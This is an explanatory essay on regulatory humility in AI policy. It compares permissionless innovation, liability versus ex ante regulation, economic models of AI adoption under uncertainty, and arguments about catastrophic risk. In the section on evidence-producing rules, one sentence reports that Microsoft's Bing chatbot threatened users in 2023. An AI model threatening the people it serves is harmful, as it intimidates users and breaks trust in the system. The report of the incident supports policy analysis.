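# Regulatory humility as an argument for adaptive AI governance

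## What regulatory humility claims and how it is applied to AI

Regulatory humility is the principle that regulators should recognise the limits of their knowledge and foresight, and limit their rules accordingly. The idea developed in American debates over internet policy in the early 2010s, and since 2016 researchers and officials have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). Adam Thierer has defended it at length, first at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University in Virginia, and then at the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington. He argues that governments should let developers release AI systems by default and deal with harms as they appear. Other writers agree that regulators know little about how AI will develop, but favour different responses, such as better-equipped agencies or laws that legislators revise regularly.

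Much of the dispute is about timing. Ex ante regulation, such as licensing or required safety tests, applies before harm occurs, while ex post governance applies afterwards, through lawsuits, product recalls and consumer-protection enforcement. Thierer's preferred default is permissionless innovation, which lets people try new technologies without prior approval unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, a family of rules that restrict an activity before anyone has proved harm. Thierer usually describes the strict version, in which the developer must first prove safety, but many ex ante rules, such as a duty to publish test results, demand far less.

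### From Hayek's knowledge problem to the FTC

The argument goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". Writing about central planning, Hayek argued that the knowledge needed to direct an economy is scattered among a great many people and that no central authority can collect it. Economists call this the knowledge problem. Maureen Ohlhausen, who became a commissioner of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2012, applied Hayek's argument to regulation. The FTC enforces consumer-protection and competition law across most of the American economy.

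*Regulatory Humility in Practice* (Ohlhausen, 2015) defines regulatory humility as "recognizing the inherent limitations of regulation and acting in accordance with those limits". Ohlhausen gives several reasons why regulators have limited knowledge. The relevant information is spread across an industry's firms and takes a long time to collect. Much of it is practical skill that even the people who have it cannot fully explain, such as how to ride a bike or run a board meeting. The information regulators do collect becomes outdated as the industry changes.

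In her version, the regulator needs to know more when the rule is more prescriptive and the industry more complex. The knowledge problem is therefore a strong argument against giving detailed instructions to a complex industry, but a weaker one against short, general prohibitions, which require less information whether they take effect before or after harm occurs.

The Mercatus Center (2013) urged "restraint and humility in the face of uncertain change" in a filing to the FTC about the Internet of Things, meaning everyday devices that connect to the internet. Then, in October of that year, Ohlhausen (2013), in *The Internet of Things and The FTC*, asked officials to approach new technologies with "a dose of regulatory humility". She wanted officials to study a new technology, work out its benefits and likely harms and, if harms do arise, check whether existing law covers them before assuming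 that new rules are necessary. In 2014 Ohlhausen wrote in *The Procrustean Problem with Prescriptive Regulation* that the FTC's way of working suits what Thierer calls permissionless innovation. Thierer's papers on AI quote her 2013 speech.

By 2015 Ohlhausen had organized her views into three principles: humility, a focus on actual consumer harm, and the right tools. The focus on harm comes partly from the FTC's statute. A deceptive practice breaks the law only if the deception is material, which the agency treats as equivalent to harm. An unfair practice breaks it only if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no offsetting benefit outweighs. She thinks an agency with limited resources should generally use them on harms that exist or are extremely likely, not on speculative ones. She also borrows a test from the nineteenth-century French writer Frédéric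 Bastiat, who held that a good economist considers effects nobody can see yet and will tolerate a small harm now to avoid a larger one later. This test is in some tension with humility, because it requires regulators to estimate distant effects, which she thinks they predict badly.

Ohlhausen prefers case-by-case enforcement to industry-wide rules. To bring a case, the FTC needs facts about one company, and that company usually holds most of them. The outcome generally binds only that company, so a mistaken decision does limited damage, but other companies have to infer from the case what the law requires of them. In *The Procrustean Problem of Prescriptive Regulation* (October 2015), she added industry self-regulation as another tool. A voluntary code can change faster than a statute, and it is partly enforceable because the FTC can pursue a company for deception if it publicly promises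 to follow a code and then breaks the promise.

Ajit Pai applied the principle to AI as chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone and broadcasting regulator. At an FCC forum on AI and machine learning in November 2018, he called regulatory humility a foundational principle for government, according to Digital Watch's *US FCC chairman emphasises the need for 'regulatory humility' towards AI*. He warned that early intervention could close off paths to innovation, and said it would be foolish for government to try to manage how such technologies evolve. He still wanted agencies to stay informed. He also worried that AI might perpetuate bias in decision-making, as Next TV's *Pai Advises Real Regulatory Humility on Artificial Intelligence* reported, so his restraint did not depend on thinking the technology harmless.

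### The argument for a permissive default

Thierer and his co-authors have made the case for AI in several papers since 2016. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Regulators cannot foresee how people will use AI or what harms will follow.
2. Rules written early therefore aim at the wrong dangers and block useful applications, and they tend to stay in force after the mistake is plain.
3. People discover a technology's harms, and ways of dealing with them, largely by using it.
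4. Governments should therefore permit AI by default and correct harms afterwards, mostly with remedies that already exist.

The first of these papers was a short filing to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2016, which the Technology Liberation Front blog reproduced in full. In it, Thierer and his Mercatus colleague Andrea Castillo responded to proposals for a federal AI agency and for certification of AI systems before release. They called for a policy "rooted in humility and a recognition that we possess limited knowledge about the future", though they also cited forecasts of large economic benefits. Part of their case was that the term AI covers voice recognition, fraud detection and medical diagnosis, and its boundaries keep moving, so a rule meant for one application can easily cover another.

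Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell (2017) expanded the filing into a full paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*. To explain why early rules misfire, they cite the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that regulation deals in general categories and that no regulator can write a specification that fits every contingency. In his view, regulators often guess wrong about which things are dangerous, and they compensate with blanket prohibitions that also rule out some actions that would have increased safety. Thierer and his coauthors also argue that people often find sensible answers to hard problems only through trial and error, so restricting experiments also restricts the search for solutions.

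Thierer's R Street paper *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023) gives the fullest treatment of a separate claim, that early rules persist. Besides American telecommunications law, his main example is the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which requires an environmental impact statement for major federal actions. The first statements ran to a few pages. They now average more than 600 pages, plus appendices of over 1,000, and take four and a half years to complete. Some academics have proposed the statute as a model for compulsory audits of algorithms. Thierer expects that such audits would grow in the same way and give opponents of AI a way to delay it. The example does show that a modest procedural duty can grow into a large one, but it is a single statute and mostly concerns building things in particular places, where neighbours have reasons to object that they would not have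 with software.

The authors conclude from these premises that new technology should be "innocent until proven guilty", and that those who want precautionary rules must show why experiments should stop. The 2017 paper includes a ten-point checklist for policymakers, with advice to remove barriers to entry, rely on the common law, wait for insurance markets to respond, and keep "targeted, limited legal measures for truly hard problems", among other things. In a footnote, the authors make an exception for threats that are catastrophic and irreversible, and they also accept closer public oversight of software that police and courts use to predict crime or set sentences. In the second R Street study, *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, Thierer (2023) concedes that some ex ante constraints may eventually become necessary, but writes that forbearance will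 "often" be the best first option.

Regulators' ignorance is not enough to establish the argument's conclusion, because regulators who cannot foresee harms also cannot foresee how bad the harms of a permissive policy will be. The argument also needs the premise that society can repair the damage from a harmful product more easily than the damage from a bad rule. Thierer supports that premise mostly with his list of remedies.

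### The remedies and how they would work

The April 2023 study has the longest version of the list. It combines existing law with soft law, meaning non-binding standards, codes and best practices.

| Instrument | Who acts | How it would correct a harm |
|---|---|---|
| Codes and best practices | Companies, trade associations, professional bodies | Members rewrite the guidance when a problem appears, without waiting for a legislature. A company that departs from a code it has adopted may have to explain itself in public. |
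| Multi-stakeholder standards | Government conveners, developers, academics, activists | Officials bring the parties together, and the parties agree on a fix that developers can build into their products. |
| Audits and impact assessments | Developers, outside auditors | The auditor looks for bias or faults in a system, and the developer repairs them. |
| Product recalls | Regulators of vehicles, medical devices and consumer goods | The agency has a defective product repaired or taken off the market. |
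| Torts and contract law | Injured people, customers, courts | A court awards compensation. The prospect of more lawsuits, and the demands of insurers, push other developers towards safer designs. |
| Consumer-protection law | The FTC, state attorneys general | The agency acts against a company that misleads consumers or causes them substantial harm. |
| Civil-rights and sector statutes | Agencies, courts | An employer or lender that discriminates by algorithm answers to the same law as one that discriminates without it. |

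Thierer's strongest example is the automated car. In 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) considered requiring its approval before any highly automated vehicle went on sale, similar to aircraft certification. The agency said that certifying an aircraft typically takes three to five years, and that the Boeing 787 took eight years and about 200,000 hours of staff time. The Department of Transportation dropped the idea and issued voluntary guidance in numbered versions, like software. NHTSA kept its power to order recalls. According to Thierer, the agency used that power in February 2023 to have Tesla update its "full self-driving" software in more than 300,000 vehicles. He thinks this arrangement can serve as a model for other uses of AI.

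Cars are a favourable example, however, because they have an identifiable manufacturer, a crash is hard to miss, and Congress gave NHTSA its recall powers long before automated driving. It is less clear which agency would recall a general-purpose language model, or how it would do so once thousands of people had downloaded copies.

Some of the listed instruments apply before any harm occurs. A developer can audit a system before release, and a technical standard can shape a product while engineers are still designing it. In 2014, the International Organization for Standardization issued safety requirements for personal care robots, which the 2017 paper cites as an example of work that could continue for AI. Thierer welcomes such measures as long as they remain voluntary, so he objects partly to acting early and partly to compulsion. The argument from ignorance applies mainly to acting early.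 An industry committee that writes a standard for a new technology also has to guess about the future, even if its members know more about the product than legislators do and can change their minds faster.

Thierer and colleagues acknowledge that soft law has its own dangers. Agencies can use threats to extract "voluntary" commitments that they have no legal authority to impose. The strongest companies may also come to dominate the process, and its informality may make that capture harder for outsiders to see and reverse.

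A more serious difficulty is that the same authors are uneasy about strong remedies after the fact. The 2017 checklist tells policymakers to retain and expand the immunities that protect online intermediaries from liability for what third parties do. In the March 2023 study Thierer counts "ex-post liability threats" among the dangers to AI companies, along with compliance costs, and in April he wonders whether American tort law will burden developers too much. These worries are reasonable, but if lawsuits are meant to replace rules made in advance, limiting them makes it harder to justify going without those rules.

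### Agency resources and rules on conduct

In a later Mercatus brief, *Shaping the AI Revolution*, Matthew Mittelsteadt (2024) starts from the same uncertainty but wants government to do considerably more. He expects the main AI policy concerns of the future to differ from those that legislators try to predict today. He also writes, more bluntly than Thierer, that policymakers cannot reduce AI's dangers without knowing what they are, and cannot find out without "extensive practical use of the technology". He therefore opposes requiring developers to certify a model as free of risk before release, which he considers impossible given the limits of laboratory testing. Few people would disagree with him about certifying zero risk, but his reasoning is a weaker argument against requiring developers to run some tests and report the results, because laboratory tests can find some dangers without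 finding all of them.

Most of the brief is about regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, information and legal powers that a government needs to act competently. Mittelsteadt wants agencies to report their gaps in talent and technology. He calls for more funding for the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws that had fallen behind for lack of staff. He also wants scholarships for AI students who agree to work for the federal government. He would give investigators forensic tools to identify AI-generated material and trace the model behind it. He proposes regular surveys of how widely people use AI, and wants Congress to empower the AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology to study particular problems, such as AI-related cyberattacks, as they come up.

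Where law is necessary, Mittelsteadt would regulate conduct rather than models. Fraud and theft have been crimes for centuries, whereas a legal description of today's models will soon be out of date. One of his examples is an FCC ruling on the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a robocall statute that mentions no particular technology. The FCC clarified that the statute covers AI-generated voices, so no new law was needed.

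Thierer and Mittelsteadt draw different conclusions from a 2022 Stanford white paper on federal agencies' failure to carry out their AI assignments. Thierer sees the failure as a sign that formal law cannot keep up, and so as a reason to rely on soft law and existing remedies. Mittelsteadt focuses on a 2020 executive order that told agencies to identify the powers they already had over AI, with which only 12 percent complied. He blames bad timing and the lack of anyone in charge, and he wants the White House budget office to coordinate a second attempt. His reading seems better. Recalls and consumer-protection cases depend on officials who know which laws apply to AI, so the low compliance is a problem for Thierer's programme as well.

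### Adaptive governance and ex post governance

Adaptive governance means designing rules and institutions to be revised as evidence arrives. Thierer tends to equate it with acting after harm occurs. His March 2023 study contrasts two visions of policy, one that groups anticipatory regulation with ex ante solutions and another that groups iterative governance with ex post solutions. But whether a rule applies before or after harm is separate from how easily officials can change it. For example, a licensing law can bind developers in advance and still expire after three years unless legislators renew it.

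Mittelsteadt gives a real example. The Food and Drug Administration approves medical devices before they go on sale, a clear case of ex ante regulation. A single approval suits machine-learning software badly because the software keeps changing, so the agency proposed a more flexible process that would let developers make constant updates and still keep devices safe. The opposite combination also exists, because permissive rules can be early guesses that last. Congress wrote Section 230 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which limits what people can sue online intermediaries for after a harm has occurred, in the early days of the commercial internet. Two decades later, the 2017 paper argued for keeping and extending such immunities.

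*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies, with periodic review, repeated updating, and separate strategies for extreme risks. The paper also uses the term "ex post" to mean looking back at how a regulation has performed. A reader who took it to mean compensation after an accident would mistake the recommendation for a quite different policy.

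Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of the University of Oxford and Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich use humility to argue for this kind of revision. Their essay *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review in February 2026, responds to the European Commission's plan to amend the EU's AI Act before it had fully come into force. They accept much of what Thierer says about ignorance. They recall that in the early days of steam trains, the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at speeds above 20 miles an hour and neglected the far greater danger of exploding pressure vessels. AI regulators could easily make a similar mistake.

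Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue that regulators should act before the problems are clear. Waiting, they write, is a bit like letting pollution run its course before starting to clean up, and a government that does nothing has still made a decision that shapes society. Legislators do not have to choose between bad rules now and no rules at all, because they can change regulations later. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser therefore want regulators to gather evidence continuously, adjust the rules as they go, and improve their own methods of learning.

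Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser disagree with Thierer mainly over how long mistaken rules last. They admit that political agreement is hard to reach, that institutions prefer stability, and that rules often survive evidence against them. Thierer treats this as a reason not to write the rules, while they treat it as a fault in the design of institutions that governments can repair. They do not say which legal device would repair it, such as an expiry date or a compulsory review. The amendment of the AI Act is also weak evidence that governments can do so. They themselves note that observers saw pressure from the Trump administration behind it, and lawmakers who loosen a law under pressure, before it has fully taken effect, have had little chance to learn from it.

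## Theory: when ignorance favours waiting to regulate

Long before the current AI debate, economists studied whether to act before or after harm occurs. They usually compared safety regulation, which acts before, with liability, under which courts make whoever caused a harm pay for it. Ignorance favours waiting when the possible harm is limited, someone can pay for it or undo it, and people can discover it only by using the technology. When those conditions don't hold, ignorance can favour testing the technology first or not proceeding at all.

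### Shavell's conditions for liability and regulation

The standard comparison of liability and regulation is *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Shavell identified four considerations: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether the injurer would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

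*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) sets out the basic model. A company spends x on precautions. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident causes harm h. Society aims to minimise x + p(x)h. Under strict liability the company pays h whenever it causes an accident, so its own expected costs are also x + p(x)h, and it chooses the right precautions. The court only has to measure the harm, and nobody in government needs to know which precautions work, so strict liability handles the knowledge problem unusually well. But courts mostly use the negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it took too little care. Courts must then decide how much care was enough, which requires much of the knowledge that regulators lack.

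Thierer's case is strongest on who knows more. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, know much more about their models than any agency does, which favours liability. However, they are sometimes unaware of what their models can do, and the threat of a lawsuit can discourage them from recording what they find. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that warns companies about putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the document to sway a jury. A legal duty to record test results would counteract this.

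Liability works much less well when the company cannot pay. A company whose assets, y, are smaller than h has at most y to lose. It therefore minimises x + p(x)y and spends too little on precautions. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Large AI developers can pay for most ordinary harms, but an epidemic started with a model's help could cost more than any of them owns.

Insurance could fill part of the gap. The 2017 Mercatus checklist tells policymakers to wait for insurance markets to respond, but Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, doubts that the right kind of insurer will appear unless the law requires developers to buy cover (*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, 2025). Trout wants this mandate to apply only to catastrophic risks, with cover provided by a specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own jointly. Such an insurer would monitor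 its customers and refuse cover to careless ones, which would also be a form of ex ante regulation, though a private one.

Victims of AI may also have trouble suing. Someone who loses money to an AI-assisted fraud may never learn which model the criminal used. If only a fraction q of injurers pay, courts can restore the incentive to take care by multiplying damages by 1/q, but the company is then less likely to be able to pay. Misuse by customers is another complication. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that tort law has a vital role in governing AI generally but is weakest at governing how companies develop frontier models, where the proposals would hold a developer negligent for what its customers do to other people.

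Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because it costs nothing until someone suffers harm. Each case is expensive, though. On the estimates Shavell cites, administration costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Regulation costs money all the time, but there are very few frontier developers to regulate. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, estimate that a reporting rule proposed under the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

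So liability works well for a chatbot that misquotes a refund policy but poorly for a model that could help someone cause mass casualties. In a companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally best.

### Learning by adoption and learning in the laboratory

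Shavell's basic model takes the risk as given, but much of the dispute over AI is about how society will find out what the risk is. Mercatus writers hold that people learn about harms largely through use. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, has worked out what follows if they are right.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) models a planner who chooses how widely society adopts AI in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b per period. With probability μ the technology is harmful, and then it also causes damage d, which is larger than b. Gans assumes that the chance of detecting the harm in the first period equals the level of adoption, rising from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

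If the planner can reverse adoption once harm appears, full adoption has an expected value of

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

where δ is the weight on the second period. The first two terms are the immediate benefit and the expected damage, and the last is the benefit of carrying on if the technology proves safe. The planner adopts fully if the total is positive and otherwise not at all. Take a benefit of 10, damage of 50 and equal weight on both periods. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt only if the chance of harm were below 20 percent. A planner who learns from use would accept a chance of up to one in three, because a loss in the first period buys useful knowledge for the second.

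Gans repeats the analysis for irreversible adoption. He also considers "lab learning", in which evidence of harm arrives at a fixed rate whether or not anyone adopts the technology. The table shows how each kind of learning changes adoption in the first period, compared with what a planner who cannot learn would choose. An optimist is a planner who initially expects the benefit to exceed the damage.

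| How society learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By adopting the technology | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a moderate pessimist |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The model therefore supports permissionless innovation most strongly where people learn by adopting a technology and can still give it up. Gans is considering harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and thinks most fears of catastrophe concern future systems of a different kind. He thinks laboratory testing suits drugs and physical products but may miss effects that depend on how people respond. A social media algorithm could look harmless in a short trial and still change behaviour once millions of people use it. In a separate working paper, Gans finds that ex post instruments, particularly liability,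 outperform ex ante restrictions in many scenarios.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, recommend going slowly. In their model, an economy with many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. There is some chance of a disaster, meaning that the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses, and a sector that has already switched may then be unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's productivity, since a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it. As long as no disaster happens, society becomes more confident according to

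dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

where μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming and λ is the rate at which it would arrive. The level of adoption does not appear in this equation. Society learns as much by waiting as by using the technology, so it should begin with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage and add others as confidence grows.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman illustrate the result by assuming a 20 percent initial chance of disaster, an expected wait of 20 years before it strikes, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. They also assume that half of the sectors that adopt the technology cannot go back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because it increases the potential damage, and because a short delay gives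 up little when the future benefits are large. When damages are small, faster progress calls for faster adoption.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private companies adopt the technology too quickly, because each bears only part of the damage it might cause. One remedy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. This requires regulators to know roughly which sectors are most dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman consider that a reasonable assumption, but Thierer probably would not.

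The models differ mainly in whether they assume that adoption itself produces knowledge. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, and suggest that trying the technology in a few sectors could then make sense. Irreversibility also matters, since even Gans's more optimistic model favours slower adoption when adoption cannot be reversed. Neither assumption about learning fits all of AI. Developers can test whether a model helps people make weapons before they release it, but they cannot learn how it will affect secondary education until people use it.

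### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much the best policy can change while ignorance stays the same. Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods and has a 10 percent chance of being harmful. Use in the first period reveals any harm, and the government then withdraws the technology. If the harm is 50, permitting it now is worth

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (10 − 50) = 14.

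The government could instead require a perfect safety test, which costs 1 and delays release by one period. That is worth

0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8.

Permission is better, as Gans's model would predict. The next table varies the size of the harm and adds two policies, a ban and a test that misses half of the harmful cases.

| Harm | Permit now | Perfect test | Test that misses half | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
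| 50 | 14 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| 110 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 500 | −31 | 8 | −16.5 | 0 |

Permission and perfect testing are equally good at a harm of 110, and testing is better above that. The poor test is never the best choice, because permission is better than it until the harm reaches 190, and from there a ban is better than both. Anyone who wants compulsory testing for catastrophic risks therefore has to show that the tests would catch most of them.

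Irreversibility strengthens the case for testing. If the government could not withdraw the technology, the harm would recur in the second period, and permission and perfect testing would be equally good at a harm of 60 rather than 110. Limited liability weakens a developer's incentive to test. A developer that receives all the benefit but can pay at most 100 in damages would gain 9 by releasing the product and 8 by testing it first, so it would release the product however large the harm might be.

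The chance of harm is 10 percent in every case, and the regulator never knows in advance whether the technology is safe. Real regulators do not have such numbers. A defender of regulatory humility could fairly argue that a government that cannot tell a harm of 50 from a harm of 500 should not attempt the calculation, but that government also cannot know that permitting the technology is the better policy.

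### Option value and irreversible harm

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The International Center for Law and Economics, an American research organisation, has used it to defend waiting to regulate. A government that waits can still regulate later, with better information, whereas early regulation may prevent some products and companies from ever existing. Option value can also support delaying a model's release, because a developer that waits can still release it next year.

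Which option deserves more protection depends on which mistake is harder to undo. Statutes tend to last, as Thierer says, but legislatures can repeal them. Nobody can withdraw a model once the public has downloaded copies of it, and some harms, such as deaths, are permanent. Permissive laws can also close off options. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock opposed a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws partly because Congress, which passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, would have been unlikely to reverse the ban or replace the state laws with federal rules.

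The same problem limits Wildavsky's argument for trial and error, on which Thierer relies. People can learn well by trial and error when they survive the errors and can tell what caused them, but it gives little guidance about an error that leaves nobody able to try again. Wildavsky also warned that bans block safety improvements as well as harms. That is still a reason to oppose a ban, but a much weaker reason to oppose a limited trial or a test before release.

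### Uncertainty and the burden of proof

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued on his blog that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical technology, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press. He wrote that catastrophe from AI is a distant possibility, like every other imagined future, and that society should "take the plunge". The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, which defines the fallacy as concluding from "we have no idea what will happen" that "it will be fine".

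Alexander considers three defences of the argument. The first is that inventions have almost never killed everyone, so the base rate is close to zero. He answers that more intelligent species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors, which gives a base rate close to 100 percent, and the argument provides no basis for choosing between the two comparisons. The second is that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. But listing outcomes does not make them equally likely, and anyone can lengthen the list by inventing more harmless ones. The third is that the probability of an unproven danger should be treated as zero, which he rejects because people often have to act on their best guess. He suggests that if an alien starship approached Earth, our ignorance about it would not reassure us.

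Alexander is right that ignorance does not imply safety, but it does not imply danger either, so his own estimate of a 33 percent chance that AI causes human extinction needs separate support. Cowen's better point, which is mostly unanswered in these replies, is that destruction is easier to describe than how a complicated society adapts, so people who argue about the future at length may talk themselves into pessimism. This is a reason to distrust high estimates, but not to assume the risk is zero.

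Thierer allows an exception to his permissive default for harm that is probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Read strictly, these conditions exclude an uncertain catastrophe. In the worked example, a harm of 500 has only a 10 percent chance, so it is not probable, yet permission is the worst choice in the table. Waiting until a danger is immediate may also leave no time to respond. The wording in the footnote to the 2017 Mercatus paper is easier to satisfy because it mentions only catastrophic and irreversible threats. If it covers any credible threat, however, the argument about frontier AI becomes one about which threats are credible, and a general appeal to ignorance cannot settle that.

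Thierer addresses these dangers in his 2023 R Street paper on existential risk (risk to humanity's survival). He favours continuous communication among governments, developers and professional bodies, along with international agreements on particular malicious uses. He opposes a global AI regulator, and he thinks calls for a pause are largely futile because many countries would not comply. The objection about compliance may be correct, but it rests on a prediction about how governments will behave, not on the limits of foresight. It is also a weak argument against national measures that do not slow development, such as reporting duties.

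The economist James Broughel replies to arguments from catastrophe by comparing them to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However little you believe him, he can always name a reward large enough to make paying look worthwhile. Similarly, a one-in-a-million chance of a harm of 500 million would outweigh every benefit in the worked example, and a critic could always propose a larger harm. Winter and Bullock also argue that AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the stakes are very large on both sides.

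Broughel's comparison is a good reason to ignore arguments that depend entirely on the size of the harm, but it does not apply to a probability of 10 percent, which is roughly the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts that Acemoglu and Lensman cite. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, object that such estimates mean little because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. If they are right, the survey cannot justify a burdensome restriction, but the case for finding out more is stronger.

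### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues start from this point in responding to politicians and researchers who want strong evidence of harm before governments adopt demanding AI rules. They argue that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study what they can measure, and there is no data on unprecedented events until they happen.

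Their solution depends on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. Scientific uncertainty can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban on certain uses, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing information. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports, whistleblower protection, and court powers to compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. When they reviewed six countries and the European Union in February 2025, none had given courts that power.

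They expect two objections. The first is cost. They reply that process rules usually cost much less than substantive ones, and that leading developers have already promised to do much of this work. The second is that disclosure will lead to heavier regulation. They answer that it might, but only if the information persuades elected governments, and that a democracy should not protect itself from such information.

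Thierer could reply more strongly by pointing to the growth of impact statements under the National Environmental Policy Act. The Act's process rule became a burden even though no one turned it into a substantive rule. Casper and colleagues do not address this kind of growth. An expiry date or a limit on the length of reports would reduce this risk, and neither requires the government to predict how AI will develop.

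### The case for building capacity early

Winter and Bullock accept more of Thierer's premise than most writers concerned with AI safety do. They say that governments have been terrible at predicting technology and that regulatory regimes are hard to change once in place. They therefore oppose strict licensing and want to avoid overregulation for now. But they also assume that AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years. They assume too that its military uses will eventually require some government oversight, and that governments need years to prepare for this oversight. Agencies have to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and obtain suitable legal powers. If they begin only when the danger is obvious, they will probably be too late.

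Most of their proposals would give governments better information and more skilled staff:

- Developers would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive information to a federal agency in confidence. Independent audits would follow later.
- Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, a basis in statute, more money and a wider mandate.
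- Employees could report serious dangers to the government even if their company had broken no law.
- Agencies would pay more for technical staff and could call on a reserve of private-sector experts in an emergency.
- The government would publish voluntary security standards to help developers protect their models from theft.
- Agencies, not legislatures, would define which models the rules cover, because agencies can update a definition faster.

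The last proposal responds to California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model.

In reply to Thierer, Winter and Bullock argue that a hands-off policy tacitly assumes AI will not become very powerful. They point out that nobody wants a free market in nuclear weapons. The comparison works only if AI is likely to become that dangerous, an assumption they leave others to defend. Their case for preparing is easier to accept because it requires only a realistic possibility of such danger. They would have governments spend almost without limit on preparation, even if a given measure had a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing. That follows only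 if the measures barely slow innovation, as they believe.

A supporter of permissionless innovation might answer that agencies with more staff and powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock call this concern legitimate and rely on elected officials to supervise the agencies. They also decline to propose wider emergency powers, because a government could abuse them. They say less about when agencies should move from preparing to imposing binding limits. They recommend rules that take effect only after a specified trigger, but don't propose one. If the first clear sign of danger is the catastrophe itself, even a well-staffed agency will act too late unless its own tests have already found the problem.

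## The record of earlier technologies and forecasts

The case for a permissive default assumes that officials predict poorly and that society can correct a harmful product more easily than a bad law. Both claims can be tested against history. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) defend both in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*. They think legislators are much more likely to err by acting too soon than by waiting too long, because companies adapt to a bad statute and inertia keeps it in place.

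### Radio spectrum and the early internet

For most of the twentieth century the FCC gave away the right to use radio frequencies. It compared applicants at hearings, chose those it thought would best serve the public interest, and specified in each licence what service the holder could offer. In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase told the FCC that a market in frequencies would work better. One commissioner asked him, "Is this all a big joke?" (Hazlett 2012, *Demsetzian Efficiency in Spectrum*). Congress did not authorise auctions until 1993, and the FCC held the first in July 1994.

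Kwerel and Williams, who both worked for the FCC at the time, cite an estimate in their 1993 article *Moving toward a Market for Spectrum* that regulatory delay in starting mobile phone service cost the US economy more than $86 billion. They also calculated that letting one Los Angeles television station use its frequencies for mobile phones could be worth over $1 billion to society. Buyers have since paid the government $52.6 billion for 27,484 licences, according to *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, though that sum does not measure what the public gained. Thierer, who uses the case in his March 2023 study, accepts that nobody can know exactly how much sooner wireless markets would have developed.

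The radio spectrum case shows that a bad rule can last a long time. It is weaker evidence about foresight, because Coase gave the commissioners the right answer 35 years before the first auction. Hazlett's *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* gives four reasons for the delay, including the regulators' own interest in influencing broadcasting. Humility might have made them listen to Coase more carefully, but it would not have removed that interest.

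Thierer's favourite contrast is the internet. In July 1997 the Clinton administration published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, which said that the private sector should lead, that governments should avoid unnecessary restrictions, and that any law that was needed should be simple and minimal. In 2021 the US digital economy produced $2.41 trillion of value, or 10.3 percent of GDP, and employed 8 million people. These figures measure the sector's size, but not how much of its growth came from the policy.

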